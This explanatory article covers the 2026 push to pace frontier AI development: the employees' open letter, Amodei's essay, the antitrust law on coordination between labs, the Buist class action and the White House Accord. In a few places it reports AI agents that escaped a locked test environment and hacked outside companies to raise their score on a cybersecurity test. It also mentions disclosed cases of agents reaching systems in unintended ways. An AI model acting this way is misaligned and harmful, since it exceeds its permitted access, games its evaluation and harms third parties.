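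The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Zvi Mowshowitz calculated in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) that about 4% of the labs' employees had signed, and only 1.9% at Google, but that a much larger share of the best-known researchers had.

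The signatories wanted the government to help build the means of slowing AI development. They did not call for a slowdown yet, and they made no commitments themselves, including to slow their own work. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, but their signatures did not bind their employers. Antitrust law did not prevent them from making the request together. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, competitors may lobby the government together, even for a law that would restrict competition.

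Seventy signatories added comments, and they had not all endorsed the same thing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed so that any attempt would at least be planned in advance. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down meant moving more research to safety, not doing less of it. Lauren Deason of Meta supported the effort but wanted "much more clarity" about what the central phrase meant.

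The signatories also disagreed about who should act. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the labs would start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thought the risks too serious for voluntary commitments and wanted binding regulation. One Google engineer proposed working with China, while an OpenAI employee insisted that the United States keep its lead. All of them could sign because the statement supports having the option to slow down without calling for its use. Mowshowitz has long drawn this distinction, and until that summer he would have opposed forcing the labs to slow down.

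### Amodei's essay and the replies

An incident at OpenAI changed his mind, and other people's. On 21 July the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, and later told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

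Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development, and because a more capable swarm of agents that misbehaved as OpenAI's had could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about misbehaviour. He now called them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and argued that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and he proposed three steps.

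- Embedded evaluators: each company gives outside experts, such as those of METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Democratic coordination: frontier AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

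The legal difficulty was in the second step. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support". In a footnote quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight, he explained that he meant "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". The firm adds that the limits he had in mind could cover computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.

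Altman replied the same day that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed the plan. Altman accepted only one concrete step, admitting evaluators, and it was the only step that companies could take without an agreement between them.

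The two most important governments were unenthusiastic. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must show that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

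A decision that a company makes alone falls outside section 1, so Anthropic may delay a model for six weeks and tell everyone why. But an agreement doesn't need a signature, and courts often infer one from conduct. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a group of Texas cinemas had written to eight film distributors to demand minimum ticket prices at competing cinemas, and each letter named all eight. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court held that, even without proof that they had spoken to one another, it was enough that each knew of the common plan and gave its "adherence" to it.

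The Court held in 1954 that companies do not conspire merely by acting alike, even knowingly. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) it added that a judge should dismiss a complaint unless it contains facts that make a real agreement plausible. Lawyers look for "plus factors", such as private meetings or a decision that would make no commercial sense unless rivals did the same. Anthropic's explanation of February 2026 is awkward in this respect. If a company slows down after saying publicly that it would be unwise to stop while its competitors press on, a plaintiff will ask what it knew about them.

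Public statements can serve as evidence too. In October 2008 the chief executive of the airline AirTran told investment analysts that he would consider charging for a first checked bag, but would rather follow a bigger rival. Within three weeks Delta and then AirTran had announced the fee. Passengers sued, and in 2010 a judge let the case go forward. The airlines won in 2017 because the passengers could not rule out that Delta had decided independently. Companies that win such a case may still spend years defending it.

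### When an agreement is illegal

Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and "naked" agreements among competitors to restrict output, as illegal per se, without examining their motives or effects. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight considers the choice between these standards decisive for a pacing agreement, and doubts that any safety justification could save one that a court classed as naked.

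In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for limiting competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that the lowest bidder would design dangerous buildings. The Court held that nobody may defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The claim that racing makes AI companies careless is the same kind of argument, even if it is true. In 1990 the Court also condemned a boycott by lawyers for poor defendants in Washington, who argued that higher fees would get their clients better representation.

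Restricting research instead of sales doesn't help the companies either. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution-control devices. The carmakers settled and promised not to do it again. Their agreement delayed a safety improvement, whereas a pacing agreement is meant to improve safety, but in both cases rivals decide together how quickly to innovate.

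A joint safety standard has better prospects, because courts usually apply the rule of reason to standards that give buyers useful information about a product. According to Holland & Knight, a judge would view a collaboration described as a promise to "collectively slow capability development" very differently from one described as a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

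Congress has given joint research some antitrust protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1984, which Congress has since extended twice, courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. If the participants notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), anyone who sues them can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. But the act excludes agreements that restrict participants' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect confidential information. The act could therefore cover a joint institute set up by rival labs to study deceptive models, but not a promise by those labs to train their own models more slowly.

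No agency can waive the Sherman Act. The Justice Department can say it does not intend to sue, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs still can, so a full exemption has to come from Congress. A narrower route already exists under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets federal officials sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 for medical supplies during the pandemic.

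### Buist v. Anthropic

Six days after the essay appeared, four consumers filed a class action in federal court in northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that these competitors agreed to slow the improvement of their products. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

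They rely on press reports and named executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On this theory, Amodei's essay was the offer and the replies were the acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

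Lehane's remark is the plaintiffs' best evidence because it shows contact between competitors, not just similar opinions. But it does not show what the companies were working on, and joint testing of models would probably be lawful. The case against SpaceXAI, which Lehane did not mention, is the weakest. It rests on three words of agreement from Musk, who went on to say that research would probably not slow.

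The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. This is a harsh reading, because saying that a plan would need the government's permission does not clearly amount to agreeing to carry it out without permission. Companies will stop making such requests if they are treated as confessions. Altman's decision not to wait supports the plaintiffs' case better, though it is equally consistent with a belief that OpenAI was acting legally.

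Harm may be the hardest part to prove. Consumers have to show that they paid more or received worse products because of the agreement, and six days is very little time for either to happen. They would then have to estimate how good a chatbot would have been if nobody had slowed down. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and after the engineers' case they do not need to. But this leaves the companies free to present whatever they did as a genuine safety project and ask for the rule of reason.

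In such a case, the companies would normally first ask the judge to dismiss it under *Twombly*. The first ruling usually takes months, so a case filed in September would ordinarily still be waiting for one in December. Even an early dismissal would not settle whether a real pacing agreement is legal, because the judge might find only that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged one.

### Does anyone need a waiver?

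In the essay, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let Anthropic and its rivals hold certain conversations about safety. Ten months earlier, Felstead (2025) had argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the mere risk of antitrust scrutiny might deter labs from cooperating even where the benefits were clear.

OpenAI answered that it could start without one. Some antitrust lawyers agree, up to a point. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller (2026), a lawyer at the firm V&E, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because existing procedures offer several degrees of protection and oversight. The disagreement with Anthropic is smaller than it looks, because "safety cooperation" covers both sharing test results and agreeing on caps for computing power, and existing law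 is much more permissive about sharing test results.

The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the leading companies to protect themselves from competition. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports the same worry among lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology firms. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that expensive rules would stifle new companies, and notes family and funding links between Anthropic and METR. Karpf (2026), writing from the left in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to go public.

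These critics are right about the incentives, but a voluntary agreement among the leaders would protect them poorly from competition, since it restrains only those who join and lets everyone else catch up. The objection applies better to regulation, which Amodei preferred. He wrote in the same essay that regulation was the most effective method because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, reports that at least one company was unwilling, as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted no part of a cartel. Meta's absence would weaken a slowdown without making it legal, because the per se rule applies even to competitors who are too few to control the market.

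Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to support a waiver. His record suggests he objected because he wants the government to supervise the big technology companies, and a waiver would let them supervise one another instead. He has proposed tougher antitrust laws for these companies, and in 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced models to government testing.

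Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse but still want safety talks, under interim arrangements until the federal government takes the lead. A March 2026 article in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the FTC state in advance that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, leaving companies with little official advice. Guidance is quicker than legislation, but it would not bind a court in a case like Buist. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

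### Why companies speak in parallel

A useful joint promise would be something like "none of us will train a model above a certain size until all of us have passed a certain test". Each company could check whether the others had kept it, and none would lose ground to the others by complying. But the same promise would help a plaintiff in an antitrust suit, who could quote it as a written agreement to limit output instead of having to prove an agreement from circumstantial evidence.

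Vaguer wording lowers the companies' legal risk but does less to make AI development safer. If several companies declare only that they favour pacing, a court has little to object to, but their rivals have no commitment to rely on. The drafters of the Paris Agreement could solve a legal problem by changing "shall" to "should". The same change would not help here, because competitors who informally expect one another to restrict output still have an agreement under antitrust law.

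Companies therefore tend to announce separate decisions that happen to match. Altman told the public that OpenAI would admit evaluators, without promising this to Amodei. Some companies also promise to act if others do. Another Lawfare article quotes a leading developer's expectation that it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier did so verifiably. Unlike an unconditional promise, a conditional one gives rivals a reason to stop. But it is also an open invitation of the kind that the Court described in *Interstate Circuit*, and a rival that publicly accepted it would be completing an agreement.

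Like most declarations, parallel statements are weak on withdrawal, because a company that never joined an agreement has nothing to withdraw from. Under antitrust law, however, a participant in an illegal agreement generally remains liable for what the others do until it takes a clear step to withdraw, such as telling them. A company that quietly lost interest in a joint slowdown might therefore still be legally part of it.

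By the end of November, Amodei had shifted his emphasis to legislation. In his second essay on pacing, he asks for a law to pace the whole industry and describes Anthropic's own measures as unilateral. A law would remove the antitrust problem because companies that obey the same statute are not making an agreement with each other. To support embedded evaluators, he could also cite an accord that the White House had brokered in late September.

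### The cryptography statement of 5 December

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses that their unreleased models had found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) notes that joint communications by the two rivals are rare. The statement described the companies' own conduct, whereas three days earlier they had joined Google and others in supporting a government call for better encryption, according to the Associated Press's *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026).

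The version OpenAI published has fifteen sentences. Eight state facts or opinions, for example that the weaknesses have always existed. The other seven concern what the companies do or support.

| Subject | Wording | Separate act or common promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the weaknesses | "separately found" | Separate, and expressly so |
| Telling the government | "We promptly reported" | Past acts, probably separate |
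| Newer encryption standards | "We strongly support" | A common opinion on government policy |
| Replacing their own encryption | "are aggressively bringing forward" | Separate systems, but one shared deadline, the first half of 2027 |
| Testing models | "We test our models'" capabilities | A practice of each company |
| Secrecy | "are not publishing our methods" | The same restraint by both, with no end date |
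| Safeguards | "Both companies are also increasing safeguards" | The same restriction on both companies' products |

Read strictly, the statement contains no shared promise, because the companies never use "will" or "agree" about their own conduct and neither makes its conduct depend on the other's. They also published it partly in parallel. OpenAI's text names OpenAI first, while the Associated Press story in WPXI's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses* quotes the same sentence with Anthropic first.

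The last two rows of the table come closest to a promise. Two rivals withhold the same kind of information and make their models refuse the same kind of task, and they announce both together. They must have discussed the wording, so a plaintiff could easily show contact between them. If both suppliers began refusing to test a security firm's codes, the firm could argue that they had agreed to offer a worse product. It would probably lose, since the restriction is narrow, has an obvious security purpose and would very likely be judged under the rule of reason. The companies also consulted the government closely, which would help them explain their motives but would not give them immunity.

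The statement does not announce a pause. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to suspend their cryptographic research, and AFP took the statement as a sign that they were continuing. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If they had announced together that they were stopping, they would have made the kind of promise that is riskiest under section 1, a joint promise to give up a line of research. Nothing suggests that antitrust law kept them from doing so, and they argued openly that stopping would be a mistake.

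## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 2026

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Dario Amodei's essay on pacing, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super Intelligence" here means artificial intelligence in general, because Trump signed an executive order the same day telling federal agencies to use the new name. Under the Accord, the companies pledge to check their own models and have outsiders check them too, but no signatory promises to slow down.

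Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company rather than its chief executive, Sam Altman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir among those who attended but did not sign.

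Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had all signed the White House commitments of 2023. The Accord describes duties for "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", but Microsoft and Amazon, which both train large models and have published safety frameworks for them, did not sign it.

### Sentence by sentence

The Accord is 308 words long, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the text, and other reports quote or paraphrase the rest.

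| Sentence | Who promises | Verb | Could anyone show a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company is responsible for developing its technology safely | Nobody | "we believe" | No, it is an opinion |
| This starts with robust internal processes and controls | Nobody | "starts with" | No |
| There should be four layers of controls and audits | Nobody by name | "we believe", "should implement" | No |
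| Layer 1: controls that monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and keep them from hacking | "Each company" | "implement" | Only if a company had no such controls |
| Layer 2: an internal team that checks the controls and sees that problems are fixed | "Each company" | "empower" | If there were no team |
| Layer 3: an independent external auditor or evaluator | "Each company" | partner with | If a company had engaged nobody |
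| Layer 4: an independent committee of the board | "Each company" | "designate" | Yes, the committee exists or it does not |
| The measures should increase confidence in AI | Nobody | a statement of purpose | No |
| The companies meet to set standards and best practices | The signatories | "will meet regularly" | If they stopped meeting, though no interval is given |
| These steps may later become law | Nobody | "may make sense" | No |
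| The controls and audits are critical, whether or not the law requires them | The signatories | "are committed" | In principle, but there is no date |

The Accord contains no promise to slow development and no deadline, penalty, duration or withdrawal clause. The sentences in the table make up nearly all of its 308 words. The 2023 commitments, by contrast, were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues.

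The first layer contains the most demanding words in the text, that a company's models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed incidents in which their AI agents did this. But companies are to implement controls "to ensure" that models do not behave this way, which states the purpose of the controls and does not guarantee the result. A company whose model broke into a hospital's computers could say that its controls were robust and had failed.

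The four layers closely resemble American rules on company accounts. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to assess their internal controls and to have independent audit committees on their boards. Most also had to have an outside auditor check the assessment. The Act also has provisions that the Accord lacks. Chief executives must personally certify the accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. A public body inspects the auditors, and investors can read the auditors' opinions.

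Under the Accord, the auditors' reports go to the board committee. Nobody has to show them to the government, customers or rival companies, so an outsider could find out that a company had no auditor but not that its auditor had found the controls useless. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text neither creates a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method. Because the text says "or evaluator", a company can also count a research group that already tests its models. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was formally independent but earned more from Enron for other services than for the audit.

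### "Should", "will" and "are committed"

*Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, draws on its writer's experience leading a team at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The committee negotiates binding agreements with companies to reduce the national security risks of foreign investment. By law, these agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The phrase "we believe each company should implement" does not meet that standard. The article argues that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove such a sentence false.

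The Accord uses its firmest wording near the end, where the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". This is its least important promise, since a company could attend every meeting without improving a single safeguard. It also carries the greatest antitrust risk, because it brings rivals together.

The last sentence complicates this criticism. It ends "each of our companies are committed to doing this", and "this" can only mean implementing the controls and audits. The best reading is probably that "should" applies to the whole industry, including companies that did not sign, while "are committed" applies to the six that did. Zuckerberg understood it in much the same way, writing the next day that the labs' leaders had "committed to implementing" the controls.

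The Accord therefore contains a promise to put all four layers in place, but the promise is weak because it has no deadline. A company without an external auditor in October could say it was still committed to finding one, and say the same a year later.

### What the signatories could not promise for others

Each signatory needed someone else's cooperation to keep part of the accord. The companies' promise to set standards together depends on what antitrust law allows. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that the promise may raise antitrust concerns and that plaintiffs are already suing over alleged pacing. Most of the officials quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* think that genuine safety work needs no exemption.

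A safety standard can still be illegal if rivals use it to exclude a competitor. In the early 1980s makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, feared a new plastic version. They recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote at its annual meeting against allowing plastic in its model electrical code. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court held that the steel conduit makers were not immune from antitrust liability, even though many state and local governments routinely adopted the code as law. The six companies also hope that their standards "may" become law, and a developer who could not afford the required audits might make a similar complaint.

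Trump's signature does not protect the companies that signed the accord from antitrust law. Oil companies on trial for raising petrol prices in the 1930s argued that federal officials had known of their scheme and approved it. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that officials could not grant an immunity that Congress had reserved for a specific procedure. The AI companies may feel safer meeting at the president's request, and his Justice Department would probably hesitate to sue them, but a court would not treat the request as permission.

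A chief executive cannot legally create the fourth layer, a committee of the board. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the board directs the company and only the board can create its committees. A chief executive works for the directors and can only recommend a committee to them. Zuckerberg and Musk control enough votes to replace directors who disagree. Even so, directors owe their duties to the company and all its shareholders, and a committee that did whatever the controlling shareholder wanted would hardly be independent.

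Directors may have their own reasons to agree. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board had apparently set up no system for overseeing food safety. The court's reasoning suggests that directors of an AI company should have some way of hearing about dangerous models. OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024, so the fourth layer required little new from that company.

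Trump promised the least, although his signature drew the most attention. The Accord places all its duties on "our companies" and none on the government. It says only that codifying the steps in law "may make sense" over time. Trump could not have promised much more, because Congress decides whether to pass a law and the courts decide what existing laws mean. A successor could ignore the Accord, just as Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025.

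Trump also could not offer the companies freedom from state law in return for their signatures. California has created a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois will require safety audits. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides some of them, but the statute still has to support that explanation. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, found that the agency's July 2026 draft made no meaningful argument that the ban overrides any of these laws.

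### "Morally binding" and the Federal Trade Commission

Trump called the Accord "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", and spoke of its "tremendous self-policing aspect". Unlike Harold Wilson, who called the Helsinki Final Act a "moral commitment" in 1975 while addressing his fellow signatories, Trump was describing other people's obligations.

A non-binding promise can still have legal consequences if the public relies on it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Under a policy the FTC has followed since 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

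The closest precedent comes from Safe Harbor, a 2000 arrangement under which American companies could promise to protect Europeans' personal data to an agreed standard. No American law required companies to join, but any company that publicly claimed to have joined had to be telling the truth. In January 2014, twelve companies settled Federal Trade Commission charges that they had claimed to be members after their certifications had lapsed.

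An AI company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned would be in much the same position. The Accord's reference to building "trust with customers and the public" would help the FTC show that the claim mattered to customers, as would Zuckerberg's remark that the commitment "should give people more confidence" in the technology.

A broken promise is harder to treat as deception than a false description is. "We have an independent auditor" is either true or false when a company says it. "We are committed to having one" may be sincere even if the company never hires an auditor, and a sentence beginning "we believe" mainly expresses the speaker's opinion. The FTC would probably wait until a company claimed to have done something, in a product announcement or a safety report, and then check whether it had.

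The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook settled charges over broken privacy promises in 2011 without paying a fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the agency's main way of recovering customers' money in court. Customers cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves.

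Some states' consumer laws go further. When the campaigner Marc Kasky sued Nike over its public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories, California's highest court held in 2002 that false-advertising law could apply to such statements. Nike later settled for $1.5 million. In 2004, however, California's voters restricted these suits to people who had lost money, and a chatbot subscriber would struggle to show a financial loss from a company's failure to set up a promised board committee.

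Whether the FTC acts depends partly on politics. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the agency to ensure that investigations begun under Biden did not unduly burden AI innovation. According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the agency has since cut back on cases about what AI products can do, but still pursues companies that make false claims about them. A case over an invented audit would fall into the second group.

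The FTC is already investigating some of the signatories. On 30 September, the day after the signing, it disclosed that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for weeks. AI Central reports that the probe concerns how the companies contained their agents and what they disclosed about incidents, and that the agency also plans to question METR, which audited several of them. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expects the FTC to compel executives to testify. The probe does not depend on the Accord, but the Accord gives investigators another public statement to compare with the companies' conduct.

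### Investors

Investors who bought or sold a company's securities can also sue under Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if the company knowingly or recklessly made a misleading statement about something important and they lost money when the truth came out. The rule applies most readily to Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia, because their shares are publicly traded and can fall on bad news.

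Courts have often dismissed suits over broad promises of good conduct. Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard in 2010 after an investigation found that he had broken the company's code of ethics. Shareholders sued, arguing that the code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because such a code is "inherently aspirational" and does not guarantee that everyone obeys it. A company sued over its commitments under the Accord would argue that the words "should" and "robust" are aspirational too.

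Specific statements carry more legal risk, but losses can still be difficult to prove. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, investors sued BP over its earlier statements about its safety programme and its later statements about the size of the spill. In *Ludlow v. BP* (2015) an appeals court allowed a class action over the statements about the spill's size but not over those about safety. Investors who had relied on the safety statements had no workable way to separate, across the whole class, the losses caused by being misled from those caused by the spill itself. Anyone suing after an AI accident would face the same problem.

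The rules are stricter for a company selling shares to the public for the first time, as Anthropic is preparing to do. Buyers can sue over a false statement in the registration document without showing that the company knew it was false, and the legal protection that other companies have for predictions does not cover an initial offering. Phrases like "we believe" still help, because the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honest opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. If Anthropic told investors that an independent auditor checked its controls, it would therefore need to use the word "independent" more carefully than it did at the White House.

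Joint promises still carry these risks. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists private litigation and directors' duties among the hazards of coordinated commitments, apart from antitrust. This gives a cautious company some reason to promise little and to say less about its promises afterward.

### Supporters and critics

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, supports the Accord on behalf of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. He considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard set by the industry. He says the FTC could punish broken promises, but thinks the text leaves the government's role unclear. Zuckerberg described the Accord as a starting point for industry-wide standards.

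Others objected to the self-regulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the Accord "a recipe for disaster". Lina Khan said that self-regulation by the big technology companies had been "a proven failure" and asked Congress to step in (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

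AI Central argues more specifically that every frontier lab already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board-level oversight, so the four layers require nothing new of the signatories. If Congress later turned them into law, smaller developers would have to build the same systems from scratch. The conduit makers' case shows that this worry is reasonable. But the argument depends on the existing arrangements already meeting the Accord's terms, which few outsiders can verify. AI Central also says that the companies accepted less than they had demanded in public that month. That is a fair description of Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for embedded evaluators and a slower pace, but less so of Meta, which had not wanted to take part in a joint slowdown.

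The critics of the wording and the supporters of self-regulation disagree less than it seems, because Londono's argument depends on the promises being clear enough for the FTC to tell when a company has broken one. Most of the September text is not that clear.

### The deadlines of 3 December

On 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, the six companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force Trump had announced in October, and accepted deadlines. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, leads the task force. Semafor first reported the deadlines, citing an official, and the White House published them that evening on one of its X accounts, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

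| What the Accord asks for | What the companies accepted | Date | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | When the controls must work |
| | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | What the minimum is |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Its size and powers |
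| External auditor or evaluator | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, and when the work must end |
| Board committee | "Aim to" hold a committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Whether the meeting takes place |

The dates make parts of the Accord testable. On 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor. The published list, at least, also no longer includes the words "or evaluator", which may make it harder for a company to count an existing research partner as its auditor.

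The first layer became less demanding. In September the companies pledged to implement controls during training and deployment. The December list requires a plan for those controls, then internal standards for them, but sets no deadline for putting the controls into operation. If the labs already had all four layers, as AI Central believes, it is hard to see why they needed three months to announce a roadmap.

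Only the item that depends on the board uses the softer verb "aim." The list gives no reason for the wording. Scheduling a meeting in January may simply be awkward, but this is also the item that the executives could not deliver by themselves. The list names SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX owns, so Musk's committee would presumably belong to a board that is also responsible for rockets and satellites.

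The specific dates came from a meeting between the companies and the task force, but neither the companies' consent nor the White House's announcement made them law. Stan reports that the pledges remain voluntary. The task force coordinates federal policy and must report to the president within 120 days of its creation. That role does not let it order a company to hire anyone or fine a company for missing a date. In the International Law Commission's terms, the follow-up is evidence of what the participants meant, but adding dates to a voluntary text does not make it binding.

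The form of the announcement also matters for the remedies described above. The White House published the dates, and a government statement about a company is not automatically the company's own statement. The case for deception becomes much stronger if a company repeats the commitment on its website or in a filing to investors. If a signatory does not, a regulator would have only the September text and a post on X.

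Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, attended the December meeting as one of the task force's vice chairs, so he knows what the companies agreed to, and they know that his agency can compel documents. But he may find it awkward to accuse a company of deception over a date that his own task force had agreed to postpone. None of the deadlines has passed yet, and even a company that meets the first one has no deadline for receiving a finished audit.
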